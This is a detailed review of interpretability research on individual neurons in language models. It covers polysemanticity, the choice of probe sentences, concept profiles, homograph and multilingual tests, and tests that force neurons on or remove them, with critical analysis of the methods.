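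A typical set of probe sentences is too small to reveal neurons with several meanings. A thousand negative sentences of 20 words contain 20,000 words, so a phrase that occurs once in a million words has about a 2% chance of appearing in them. A neuron could respond to hundreds of rare phrases and still get a near-perfect AP for "dog". Raising the AP threshold may not help, because the neurons that pass it may be in the layers with the most superposition. Gurnee and colleagues estimate from the models' weights that superposition is strongest in the first quarter of the layers, and Fedzechkina and colleagues found more of the neurons with an AP above 0.9 in the early layers.

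Negative sentences that are more relevant can expose a neuron's second meaning, but only if someone thinks to include them. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.95. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Headings made up so little of the non-title text that they barely affected the score.

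Polysemantic neurons distort a comparison of many concepts less than they distort a list of the neurons for one concept. If models combined concepts in neurons at random, the overlap between "dog" and "jacket" would rise about as much as the overlap between "dog" and "cat". This would make an existing grouping by category harder to see, but could not produce one.

A neuron can be mixed even when the model has enough neurons to give each concept its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. For example, a model with two neurons and two concepts could represent "dog" by activating both neurons and "tax" by activating neuron 1 while pushing neuron 2 below zero. The two concepts don't interfere, but neuron 1 responds to both.

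### Ranges of activation within a neuron

NeuronLens, a method from 2025, assigns a concept to a range of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. Its developers observed that a neuron's activations for one concept tend to cluster around a typical value, which differs from concept to concept. They define a range around this value and suppress the neuron only when its activation falls within that range. In their experiments, this removed the target concept with less damage to other concepts than silencing the neuron completely. Some of that advantage is expected, because the method changes fewer activations.

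The AP score does not account for such ranges. For example, a neuron might have an activation of about 2 on sentences about dogs, 5 on sentences about tax and 0 on all others. An activation near 2 would then always indicate a dog sentence. But if 100 of the 1,000 negative sentences are about tax, they all rank above the dog sentences, and the AP for "dog" is only 0.60. That is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.9.

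Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, exert most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their values. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. An activation range around a moderate value could therefore reliably indicate a concept but have little effect on the model.

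In recent models, a neuron can also have one meaning when its activation is positive and another when it is strongly negative. The AP search would miss the second meaning. This affects Pythia's hidden MLP neurons less, because their activation function's output hardly goes below zero.

### The dispute over neurons and features

The original argument for sparse autoencoder features was that many neurons are mixed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) rejected the neuron as a natural unit for human understanding for this reason. A well-known example of a mixed neuron is one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. But sparse autoencoder features are also hard to validate, because the usual summary scores often don't show whether a feature reflects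 something the model learned.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata retrained the image model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Nearly all the neurons in its last layer were then interpretable, compared with almost none before. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

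Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a researcher can learn almost nothing from which things share a neuron. If Cammarata is right, they share it for a reason, which would make shared neurons much better evidence about a model's concepts. But the reason may have nothing to do with meaning, as with "iy" and "diy", which are linked by spelling.

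The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly a single job is defined. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison because a description that said only "animals" would do well for a neuron that responds specifically to dogs.

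Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

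For the comparison with human categories, this example is less reassuring. The neuron has a single, clear job, but it would count as something that the Gospel and password cracking have in common. Two concepts can share a perfectly interpretable neuron because they share a word. (The AP search would probably miss this particular neuron, because it takes effect only through negative activations.)

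*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from late November 2026 by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, disputes the evidence on sparsity. It measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active part of their model untouched. The model keeps 7.8% of its active neurons in the part they measured, but about 18% when the untouched part is included. These results weaken the claim that a model relies mostly on a few neurons for any given token. The post doesn't test whether each neuron has one meaning, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

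Shone and Dunlap found that hand-picked neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

### Do the same neurons appear in other models?

Most neurons in one model have no close counterpart in another, even if the two differ only in their random starting weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed in this way and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons were active on the same text in each. A list of "dog" neurons from one model is therefore of little use for predicting what individual neurons in another respond to. But "dog" and "cat" could still share more neurons than "dog" and "jacket" in both models, even if the two represent these concepts with quite different neurons.

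Architecture may also affect how mixed the neurons are. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which sub-networks process each token. inneratom-ai reports that neurons in these sub-networks look unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them. A neuron that receives only computer code, for example, is never tested on text about dogs. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. Cammarata, by contrast, found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar.

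## Probe sentences and how they shape the result

A neuron's score for "dog" depends on the sentences researchers use to compute it. Ramaswamy (2023) argues in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* that concept-based explanations of image models can likewise depend heavily on the labelled pictures used to produce them.

### Three sources of sentences

Researchers take probe sentences from annotated text, build them from templates, or ask another language model to write them.

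Suau and colleagues used annotated text, which has the variety of real writing. But researchers using such text can study only the concepts that someone has labelled, and they don't control what else the sentences contain. For example, many newspaper sentences about dogs may be about dog bites. Wilam (2026) adds in *Calibrated concept profiles* that annotated text may overlap with the model's training data.

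A template such as "The ... is in the garden" changes only the concept word, so any difference in activation must come from that word. But the result may hold only for that template. Sentences made for probing can also be unnatural. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Na and colleagues that built sentences around a word or phrase to find neurons for it. The sentences were often ungrammatical, so the method risked finding neurons that respond to repetition instead of the concept.

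Researchers can prompt a language model to write hundreds of fluent sentences about almost any concept. The prompt sets some of the content, but the rest depends on what the writing model associates with the concept. If it describes nearly every dog as loyal, researchers will mistake neurons that respond to loyalty for dog neurons.

| Source | What it fixes | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
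| Annotated text | The label, sometimes including the sense of the word | Topic, length, style and neighbouring words |
| Templates | Everything except the concept word | Whether the result holds for other sentences |
| Prompted language model | The instructions, the sense of the word and the number of sentences | The facts, scenes and phrases that the writing model favours |

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as templates. GPT-4o wrote pairs of examples that followed a template's structure, one expressing a concept such as ambition and one not. A prompted classifier then labelled every example again, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose two examples received different labels.

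The shared structure makes it harder to tell the two sets apart by sentence length or grammar, but their vocabulary can still differ. In one pair, the ambitious character aims to reach a million followers, while the other character needs the followers to see something. A neuron that responds to "aim" or to large numbers could be mistaken for an ambition neuron. Abdelwahab and colleagues used the pairs to train linear probes, but researchers could also use them to score single neurons.

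### How the Pythia study wrote its sentences

Fedzechkina and colleagues used two prompts for each concept. In the fact prompt, they asked the writing model for ten sentences with as many facts as possible about the concept. In the story prompt, they asked for ten sentences that each tell a short story. Both prompts include the word's part of speech and WordNet definition to specify the intended sense. Both also instruct the model to refer to the concept only by its name, leave out specific types, and avoid repetition. Each prompt supplies half of the positive set.

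The paper prints sample sentences for "poppy", which WordNet defines as "annual or biennial or perennial herbs having showy flowers". For the fact prompt, GPT-4 wrote that gardeners consider poppies easy to care for. Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model, wrote the sentences for the main experiments. Its sample for the fact prompt is a scene in which a farmer admires the poppies among his crops. Its sample for the story prompt does little more than restate the definition, describing poppies as herbaceous plants that can grow annually, biennially or perennially. Either the appendix swaps the two samples or the difference between the prompts had little effect on Mistral's output.

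The negative sentences for a concept are a random sample of the sentences written for all the other concepts. This is better than taking them from another source because Mistral wrote both sets from the same prompts, so a neuron that responds only to Mistral's style will score no better than chance.

The mix of other concepts affects which neurons pass. The study's category list has 49 words besides "dog", four of which are "animal", "cat", "cheetah" and "horse". If the 1,000 negative sentences came evenly from these words, about 82 would be about animals. A neuron that responds equally to all animals and to nothing else would then have an average precision (AP) of about 0.83 for "dog", far above the threshold of 0.5. If half of the negatives were about animals, its AP would be 0.44, and it would fail. Including such a neuron is reasonable, since "dog" and "cat" ought to share neurons for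 animals in general. But the overlap between two concepts therefore depends on which other concepts the researchers study.

Almost every positive sentence contains the word "dog" because the prompts specify it. Suau and colleagues included negative sentences that use the same word in another sense, but the Pythia study did not, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that detects the concept from one that detects only the word.

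### The stability test

Before the main experiments, Fedzechkina and colleagues checked whether the choice of sentences affects which neurons they find. They had GPT-4, Mistral-7b and an internal Apple chat model with 80 billion parameters write sentences for each word in 50 word pairs. They then searched GPT-2 for expert neurons using 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 positive sentences and 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones. For each combination, they repeated the search eight times, each time with a new random sample from the same pool.

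The overlap of about 0.8 between samples means that two sets of equal size share about 89% of their neurons. Using more positive sentences increased the overlap, but only slightly beyond 300 and hardly at all between 400 and 500, so the researchers chose 400.

With 2,000 negatives, the sets overlapped less at high thresholds and varied more between samples. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest this is because a larger negative set is more likely to contain sentences related to the concept and may activate more neurons with several meanings. A simpler possible reason is that adding negatives lowers the chance level of AP, which makes the same threshold harder to reach. Fewer neurons then pass, and small sets change more from sample to sample.

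Of the three models, GPT-4 used the most varied vocabulary, with a type/token ratio (different words divided by total words) of 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the 80b model and 0.18 for Mistral. GPT-4's sentences gave a slightly higher overlap, but the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the cost and used Mistral.

In the comparison, the most varied sentences gave the most stable sets of neurons, which counts against the explanation that the neurons only look stable because the sentences are repetitive. Repetition could have this effect because, if all the sentences about dogs were identical, every sample would yield the same neurons, including those that respond to incidental details.

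Still, the test measures overlap only between samples of one model's sentences. The finding that the choice of writing model "matters little" therefore means that each model's sentences give about equally stable sets of neurons. GPT-4's sentences could select rather different neurons from Mistral's without changing the figures. The test also can't reveal a bias that all the sentences share. If the prompts lead every writing model to call dogs loyal animals, the neurons for loyalty and animals will turn up in all eight samples and raise the overlap.

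In the abstract of *ExpertLens*, the revised paper, Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the results as stable across models and datasets. How well this answers the objection depends on how much the datasets differ. Sentences that another model wrote from the same definitions would add little evidence, but text not written for the experiment would be a much stronger test.

### Category words in the sentences

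The WordNet definitions could introduce one such bias. A dictionary definition usually gives a broader category and then the features that distinguish the thing from others in it. The definition of "poppy" mentions herbs, which became "herbaceous plants" in Mistral's sentence. WordNet's definitions of "bus", "bicycle", "motorcycle" and "tank" (in the military sense) all contain the word "vehicle".

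The researchers told the models that wrote the probe sentences to leave out specific types of a concept, so the sentences for "animal" shouldn't mention dogs. But they didn't tell the models to leave out the broader category, so the sentences for "dog" may well mention animals. Some of the taxonomy that the study finds in Pythia could therefore have come from the probe sentences.

For example, suppose again that the negatives come evenly from the other 49 words on the category list, and that a third of the sentences for each of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" contain the word "animal". A neuron that detects only this word would have an AP of about 0.51 for each of the four animals and about 0.94 for "animal" itself. It would therefore count as a neuron that all four animals share with their category, a pattern that Fedzechkina and colleagues take as evidence of a hierarchy. But this neuron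 would not be evidence that the model represents dogs as animals, because it only detects a word that is already in the sentences.

This is an inference from the prompts, and the paper doesn't report how many category words its sentences contain. The results by category only partly fit it. In the largest Pythia model, the four vehicles share a larger proportion of their common neurons with "vehicle" than the four animals do with "animal", and WordNet defines a dog as "a member of the genus Canis" without using the word "animal". But the vegetables score nearly as high as the vehicles, although WordNet defines a carrot as an edible root and a potato as an edible tuber. The model writing the sentences may also call a carrot a vegetable without any definition, particularly when the prompt asks for as many facts as possible.

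Researchers could test this explanation by having the writing model produce a second set of sentences without definitions or broader category names, and removing any sentence that still names the category. They would then repeat the search and compare the overlaps. If the word "animal" had produced much of the original overlap, the new overlap should be much smaller. An easy first step would be to count how often each category word appears in the existing sentences, because a word that appears in only 2% of them can't have much effect.

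### When new sentences change a neuron's label

A neuron's meaning can also seem narrower than it is. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example from a small network trained on image captions. One half predicts the next word and the other predicts what the picture looks like. Of the five-word phrases in the captions, "finish line at a horse" most activated the output unit for the word "race", with an activation of 9.45, which suggests a neuron for horse racing.

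They then generated phrases instead of searching for them. Their program starts with a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary at each of five positions and gradually shifts it towards words that raise the activation, until one word remains at each position. The resulting phrase was ungrammatical but had an activation of 13.32, and it contained "horseback" and a misspelled "motorcycles". Poerner and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to both horse and motorbike racing. Sajjad and colleagues cite this neuron as a "horse racing" neuron that turned out to be a general "racing" neuron.

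The evidence for the broader label is a single phrase that mixes both kinds of words, so it doesn't show how strongly motorbikes alone activate the unit. The broader label is also expected, because this unit is trained to predict "race" after any suitable phrase. Still, the example shows that the best phrase in a collection of captions can suggest too narrow a label.

The captions were also misleading about grammar. Because captions contain words such as "a" and "the", the caption phrases that most strongly activated the visual half of the network made it seem to respond to those words. The generated phrases that activated it most strongly rarely contained them. However, generated phrases are often nonsense, and a neuron's response to nonsense may be weak evidence of what it does in ordinary text.

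The same problem affects transformers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron may seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. They attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the text researchers use, since common collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. A neuron can therefore seem to have different meanings in different collections. They found the same effect for linear combinations of activations, so replacing neurons with directions doesn't solve the problem.

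Some neurons may be less affected by the choice of probe sentences. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that make one particular next word more likely, and argues that these should behave consistently in any context. The prompts for each neuron also came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron might reach its highest activation in only one kind of text. The Pythia study's sentences came from one model and two prompts, so they were in some ways a narrower selection than the captions.

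### Calibrated concept profiles

In November 2026, Wilam, a researcher at University College London, proposed a way to measure how much a result depends on the prompts. The method treats a neuron's response to a concept as a distribution, because the activation changes with the rest of the prompt. Wilam tested it on OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code with 147,456 MLP neurons, using about 569,000 prompts that cover 188 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop.

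The first step is to specify the distribution of prompts. Wilam listed what can vary around a construct, such as variable names, nesting, length and the other constructs nearby, and measured how often each occurs in 253,398 Python files. A program then generates prompts in which they occur at the same rates and logs every choice it makes.

It generates three sets. In set A, the construct plays its role; for example, "for" opens a loop. Set B contains the same word outside that role, such as in a comment, a string, or another grammatical role if it has one. Set C is ordinary code, generated without targeting any construct, and shows how each neuron normally behaves.

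Wilam reads each neuron's activation $x_j$ at the first token of the construct and converts it to the neuron's own scale. The profile is the difference between the averages for sets A and B:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad p_j = \bar z_j(A) - \bar z_j(B)$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on set C, for the same class of token in the same fifth of the prompt. If $p_j$ is 2, the neuron's response to the loop is two standard deviations above its mean response to the word "for" alone. A neuron that detects only the word has a $p_j$ near zero, but the AP search in Pythia would count it as an excellent detector.

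To measure noise, Wilam generates the prompts twice, with the same eight basic forms of each construct but different surroundings. This gives two profiles, each a list of 147,456 numbers. The distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists when one treats them as vectors. This distance is the noise unit for the construct. The median cosine was 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.17. About 56 of the 720 prompts in a set were typically enough to come within a cosine of 0.99 of the full profile.

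Two null tests check whether the profile is an artefact of the calculation. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set, so both should produce only noise. For the 31 constructs Wilam tested, the real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles and 12.8 times as large as the 95th percentile of the split-half profiles.

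Because the program logs every choice, Wilam could also reweight the prompts to calculate the profile for a different mix of contexts. Reweighting moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units, and only 4 of the 188 constructs moved by less than one unit. The mix of contexts therefore matters more than which prompts are in the sample. The stability test on GPT-2 measured only the effect of the sample, so its overlap of 0.8 may considerably understate how much the neurons would change with different prompts.

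The noise unit used to measure the shift is small, partly because both draws use the same basic forms, and Wilam warns that it is too small to serve as a confidence interval. After the change of mix, the profiles still had a median cosine of 0.91 with the originals, so most of each profile was preserved.

The study also shows how hard it is to match two sets of prompts. Wilam wanted neighbouring constructs to appear about equally often in sets A and B, with differences of at most 15 percentage points. For each of the eight constructs this check covers, the largest difference was between 19 and 68 points. Correcting the mismatch moved the profile of "for" by 2.95 noise units and that of "with" by 5.50. Matching English sentences about dogs and jackets would be harder than matching Python code, where a program can identify every construct exactly.

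### What the profiles show about shared neurons

To compare constructs, Wilam takes the 5% of neurons with the largest values in each profile (7,373 neurons). The overlap between two constructs is the share of these neurons that they have in common (not the Jaccard overlap). Two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.05. Two draws of the prompts for "for" had an overlap of 0.87, which sets a practical maximum.

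The word "for" can open a loop or form part of a comprehension, a short expression that builds a list. These two roles shared only about a quarter of their neurons (0.25 to 0.27). A loop at the start of a line and an indented loop shared about half (0.49), although they do the same thing. The model receives them as different tokens because the indented "for" includes a space. The neurons for this word therefore depend on both its form and its role. Similarly, the neurons for "dog" could depend on both the animal and the form of the word, which would matter if the probe sentences contain mostly singulars for one concept and mostly plurals for another.

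Wilam also grouped the constructs by how many neurons they share. The groups matched the categories in the study's list better than they matched the categories of Python's grammar. For example, the 69 exception classes (names for types of error) and the 12 types of warning formed clean groups, but statements and expressions, a basic division in the grammar, did not separate. Among the grammatical families, only the four kinds of comprehension grouped together.

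This grouping resembles the finding that "dog" and "cat" share more neurons than "dog" and "jacket". But words for the same kind of thing also tend to appear in the same contexts. In Python code, the name of an exception often follows "except" or "raise". OpenCoder processes text from left to right, and Wilam recorded the activations at the first token of each name, so some of the shared neurons probably respond to the words before the name. We can't tell from the grouping alone how much of the overlap comes from the kind of thing and how much from its usual context.

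Wilam then tested whether the model uses these neurons. For 16 constructs, the prompts include places where the grammar determines the next token, such as the colon after "try". Setting a construct's 7,373 neurons to zero raised the model's loss at these places by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, so the probability of the correct token was about a third lower than with random neurons zeroed. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, and for "try" it was 5.95 nats. Early in training, the median was only 0.06 nats.

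These results show that the groups matter for predicting Python code, but they don't show what any single neuron contributes. A larger effect also doesn't mean a better list. When Wilam chose the neurons without considering the kind of position, removing them had an even larger effect (0.73 nats), because the list then included neurons that are highly active at those positions regardless of the construct.

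An untrained copy of OpenCoder gives a baseline for stability. Its weights are random, so it can't represent loops, yet its neuron lists from two draws of the prompts had a median overlap of 0.28, more than five times the chance level. This overlap must come from the prompts and the architecture. After the first stretch of training, the overlap was 0.84. A linear probe was much less informative about training because it already separated sets A and B with a median accuracy of 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, which left almost no room for later differences.

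All of this concerns Python constructs in one model. To apply the method to English, researchers would need a program that labels each word's role, and a way to define what counts as the same word outside that role. For "dog", set B could contain phrases such as "hot dog". Matching the neighbouring words would also make "animal" equally common in both sets, so a neuron that detects only "animal" would no longer look like a neuron for dogs.

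## Whether the neurons follow the concept and affect the output

Nearly all of the Pythia study's positive sentences for "dog" contain the word "dog", so a neuron that detects only the word could be mistaken for one that detects the concept. To tell the two apart, researchers can use the word with a different meaning or express the same meaning with a different word, for instance through translation. These tests don't show whether the model also uses the neurons when it writes.

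### One word with two senses

The 297 harder concepts in the dataset of Suau and colleagues are homographs, words with the same spelling but different meanings, such as "lead" for the metal and "lead" for an advantage in a race. Detecting the word does not help identify the concept, because the word also appears in the negative sentences.

The table gives the share of concepts for which a model had at least one neuron above the threshold, for five of the ten models.

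| Model | Ordinary senses (AP of 0.997) | Homographs (AP of 0.985) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1.04% | 5.72% |
| BERT large | 7.51% | 5.72% |
| GPT-2 large | 15.03% | 3.37% |
| RoBERTa large | 14.66% | 5.05% |
| RoBERTa large, further trained on MNLI | 17.86% | 4.04% |

No model had a near-perfect detector for more than 17 of the 297 homographs, even though their threshold was lower. The lower threshold is probably why BERT base seems to do better on homographs than on ordinary senses. In RoBERTa large, the best scores for homographs varied widely, and many homographs, unlike the ordinary senses, had no good detector.

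The three GPT-2 models did worst, with 4, 9 and 10 homographs, while the other seven models had between 11 and 17. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can't use the words after "lead" to interpret it, while the other models use the words on both sides. Pythia also processes text from left to right and may have the same weakness, although GPT-2's lower counts could also come from differences in its training text.

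The errors in OneSec's sense labels could explain part of the poor result, because they do more harm in the homograph test. If OneSec labels a sentence about the metal as one about a race, an ordinary word detector still ranks it correctly, because the sentence contains "lead". A neuron that distinguishes the two senses will rank it on the wrong side. With a threshold of 0.985, a few such sentences are enough to make the neuron fail.

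Ordinary senses had many detectors in the early layers, but few homographs had any neurons in the first layers that passed the homograph test. This is what one would expect if many early detectors respond to words rather than meanings.

Weaker detectors seem to depend more on context. In RoBERTa large, about 73% of the top 1% of units for "chair" in the sense of a professor's position were also in the top 1% for telling that sense apart from the seat (a Jaccard overlap of 0.575). The two senses overlapped by at most 0.241, since neither is among the other's five closest concepts. The seat overlapped more with "floor" (0.328). If most of these units detected the word "chair", its two senses should have been among each other's closest neighbours.

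Fedzechkina and colleagues chose the method partly because it can distinguish senses, such as "apple" the fruit and the company. The results for "chair" support this for large sets of mostly weak detectors, the kind they use in their main comparison. The homograph test rules out neurons that detect only the word, but not neurons that detect the topic a sense usually appears with. For example, a neuron that responds to universities would also separate the professor's chair from the seat.

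### One concept in several languages

A neuron that responds to "house", "casa" and "Haus" is unlikely to be detecting one spelling. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for such neurons in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with public checkpoints. They took 200 WordNet senses from OneSec, each with 100 to 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative English sentences, and machine-translated the sentences into other languages. For each language separately, they scored the MLP neurons by AP and kept the top 500 for each concept.

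At the end of training, two languages shared on average about one sixth of these neurons (83 of 500) in BLOOM-560M, the smaller of the two BLOOM models studied. The model has roughly 98,000 hidden neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. Early in training, the languages' AP scores were much less alike.

A neuron's layer helps show whether it responds to particular words or to a concept. In the untrained model, the first layer had the most expert neurons, and its share was even larger after 1,000 training steps. An untrained network can't have learned the concept of a house, so Riemenschneider and Frank attribute these neurons to words that recur in the positive sentences. Languages shared few of the many expert neurons in the early layers. Sharing developed later in training, mostly in layers 10 to 17 of the model's 24.

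Spelling still plays some part. Languages with the same script, such as Hindi and Marathi, had more similar scores, and scores differed markedly between languages that use the Latin alphabet and those that don't. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu also had similar scores, and their scripts differ. These four belong to one language family, so related vocabulary or grammar may contribute.

The translated sentences also have the same content, including names, numbers and topics, so a neuron for natural disasters could rank among the best for "earthquake" in every language. The study gives good evidence that some neurons respond to more than a word's spelling, but like the homograph test, it can't distinguish a concept from the topics that usually appear with it.

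About five sixths of the top neurons in one language were not among the top 500 in another. Some of these probably detect particular words, and others may have narrowly missed the cut-off or been missed because of translation errors. It would be useful to remeasure the overlap between "dog" and "cat" using only neurons that make the cut-off in two unrelated languages. Riemenschneider and Frank leave relations between concepts, including hierarchies, to future work.

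### Forcing neurons to be active

Suau and colleagues forced expert neurons on to test whether they affect the output. They ranked the neurons by AP for a concept and took the top $K$. While the model generated text, they held each of these neurons at its median activation on sentences that contain the concept. The model's weights stay the same, and the prompt need not mention the concept.

They justify this with a formula for generating a text $x$ about a concept $c$:

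$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ favours fluent text, and $p(c \mid x)$ favours text about the concept. Suau and colleagues suppose that the expert neurons already provide the second factor, so that forcing more of them gives the concept more weight, until the concept overwhelms fluency. The formula motivates the procedure but doesn't describe it, because holding neurons at fixed values doesn't multiply the two probabilities.

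With 80 "bird" neurons forced on, GPT-2 large wrote about ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings". Forcing on 200 neurons, only 0.048% of the model's 414,720 units, reduced its text to repeating the word "bird". The repetition may come partly from the method. The scoring step keeps only each neuron's highest activation in a sentence, so the median value at which a neuron is held is a typical peak. A neuron that normally reaches this value on one word now stays there on every word.

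Because the model's output is partly random, a second sample with 40 neurons might have mentioned birds. A stronger test would generate many texts at each setting, count those about birds, and compare the counts with those from forcing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Two more samples suggest that forcing can produce a concept without its name. With the top 50 neurons for "lead" in a race forced, the model wrote about starting at the front and reaching the podium. With the top 100 for the metal forced, it wrote about nickel, zinc and copper. Neither text contains the word "lead", so these neurons do more than make one word likely. But the second text is about metals in general, so the neurons may again represent a topic.

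Riemenschneider and Frank applied the same procedure on a larger scale. They forced the top 500 neurons found with Spanish sentences to be active and had BLOOM-560M generate text without a prompt. They then used a program to identify the language of 100 texts per checkpoint for all 200 concepts. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote mainly in Spanish. After 400,000, it wrote mainly in English, even though the researchers had used no English sentences to choose the neurons. One sample for "earthquake" reported strong earthquakes in Japan.

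By then, the neurons evidently no longer determined the language. English was the most common language in BLOOM's training data, so the model probably defaulted to it when nothing indicated another. It is less certain whether the texts stayed on the concept, because the language counts don't measure this and the samples are uneven. With neurons found from Chinese sentences, the later "earthquake" sample discussed risks to a city and its infrastructure but didn't mention an earthquake.

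Fedzechkina and colleagues report their own causal test in an appendix to the revised *ExpertLens* paper and conclude that expert neurons are causally connected to what the model generates. In the first version, they had tested only prediction. A causal effect of the "dog" neurons as a group does not show what the neurons shared by "dog" and "cat" contribute. One could test this by forcing on only the shared neurons and counting how often the model writes about animals, including ones such as horses that were not used to choose the neurons. For comparison, one could force on the same number of "dog" neurons that are not shared with "cat".

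### Shifting a probe and shifting an answer

An intervention can change what a probe reads from the model's activations without changing the output to the same extent. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) measured both effects for the Big Five personality traits. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, the 60 items of a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait, and asked which trait each item measures. Every prompt listed all five possible answers, so a neuron could not get a high score just by detecting a trait's name.

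They scored each MLP neuron by AP, using its activation at the last token of the prompt. To make an item about one trait appear to be about another, they took the top 30% of neurons for each trait. They raised the target trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their values on that trait's items, and lowered the true trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their values on other items.

When they did this in layer 16, a linear probe on that layer switched to the target trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, and seldom switched to any other trait. Raising the target neurons was enough to shift the probe's answers to the target fairly cleanly. Lowering the neurons for the true trait mostly scattered the answers among the other traits, and only about one wrong answer in five was the target.

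The model's own answers were harder to control. When Harada and Hamada changed the top 30% of neurons across the whole model (roughly 138,000 per trait), at most about 50% of answers changed to the target, with the highest share for extraversion. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead, and the effects for the other two traits were small. Changing only the neurons in layer 16, which had shifted the probe effectively, had almost no effect on the model's answers.

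The probe's success partly follows from the study's design, because the researchers used the same 60 items to choose the neurons, set their new values, train the probe and test it. Moving a third of a layer's neurons towards their values for extraversion should make the layer look like extraversion to a classifier trained on those values. The researchers also didn't compare the chosen neurons with randomly chosen ones. Some neurons will rank in the top 30% even if none is selective, and a random ordering of 60 items with 12 positives has an average AP of 0.25.

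The weaker effect on the answers is more informative, because it shows that a probe can greatly overstate how much an intervention changes what the model does. But the model answered with a single word from a list, so the study doesn't show whether the same neurons affect free text or would make the model sound more extraverted. Harada and Hamada measured activations just before the answer, so some of the neurons may have been helping to produce the word "extraversion" rather than representing the trait.

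They also found that the top 10% of neurons for different traits overlapped far less than random sets would. They take this as evidence that the model represents the traits separately. Much of the low overlap probably follows from the design, because the items for each trait make up a quarter of the negative set for every other trait. A neuron that ranks the extraversion items first has to rank the agreeableness items lower. The negatives in the Pythia study come from many more concepts, so this effect should be much smaller there.

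### Removing neurons

Forcing neurons on shows that they can produce a concept, while removing them tests whether the model depends on them. In *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) removed neurons related to concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive ("chair" is concrete and "justice" is abstract). They chose the MLP neurons that contributed most to predicting human concreteness ratings, set them to zero, and measured how well the model's own ratings still correlated with the human ones.

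| Model | Before removal | Concreteness neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-IT | 0.472 | 0.189 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.740 | 0.660 | 0.695 |

In Gemma, removing the chosen neurons lowered the correlation by 0.283, almost six times as much as removing random ones. In Qwen, the drop was 0.080, less than twice the 0.045 for random neurons. Qwen's agreement with people was higher to begin with and mostly remained after the removal, so much of what it uses to judge concreteness must be outside the removed set.

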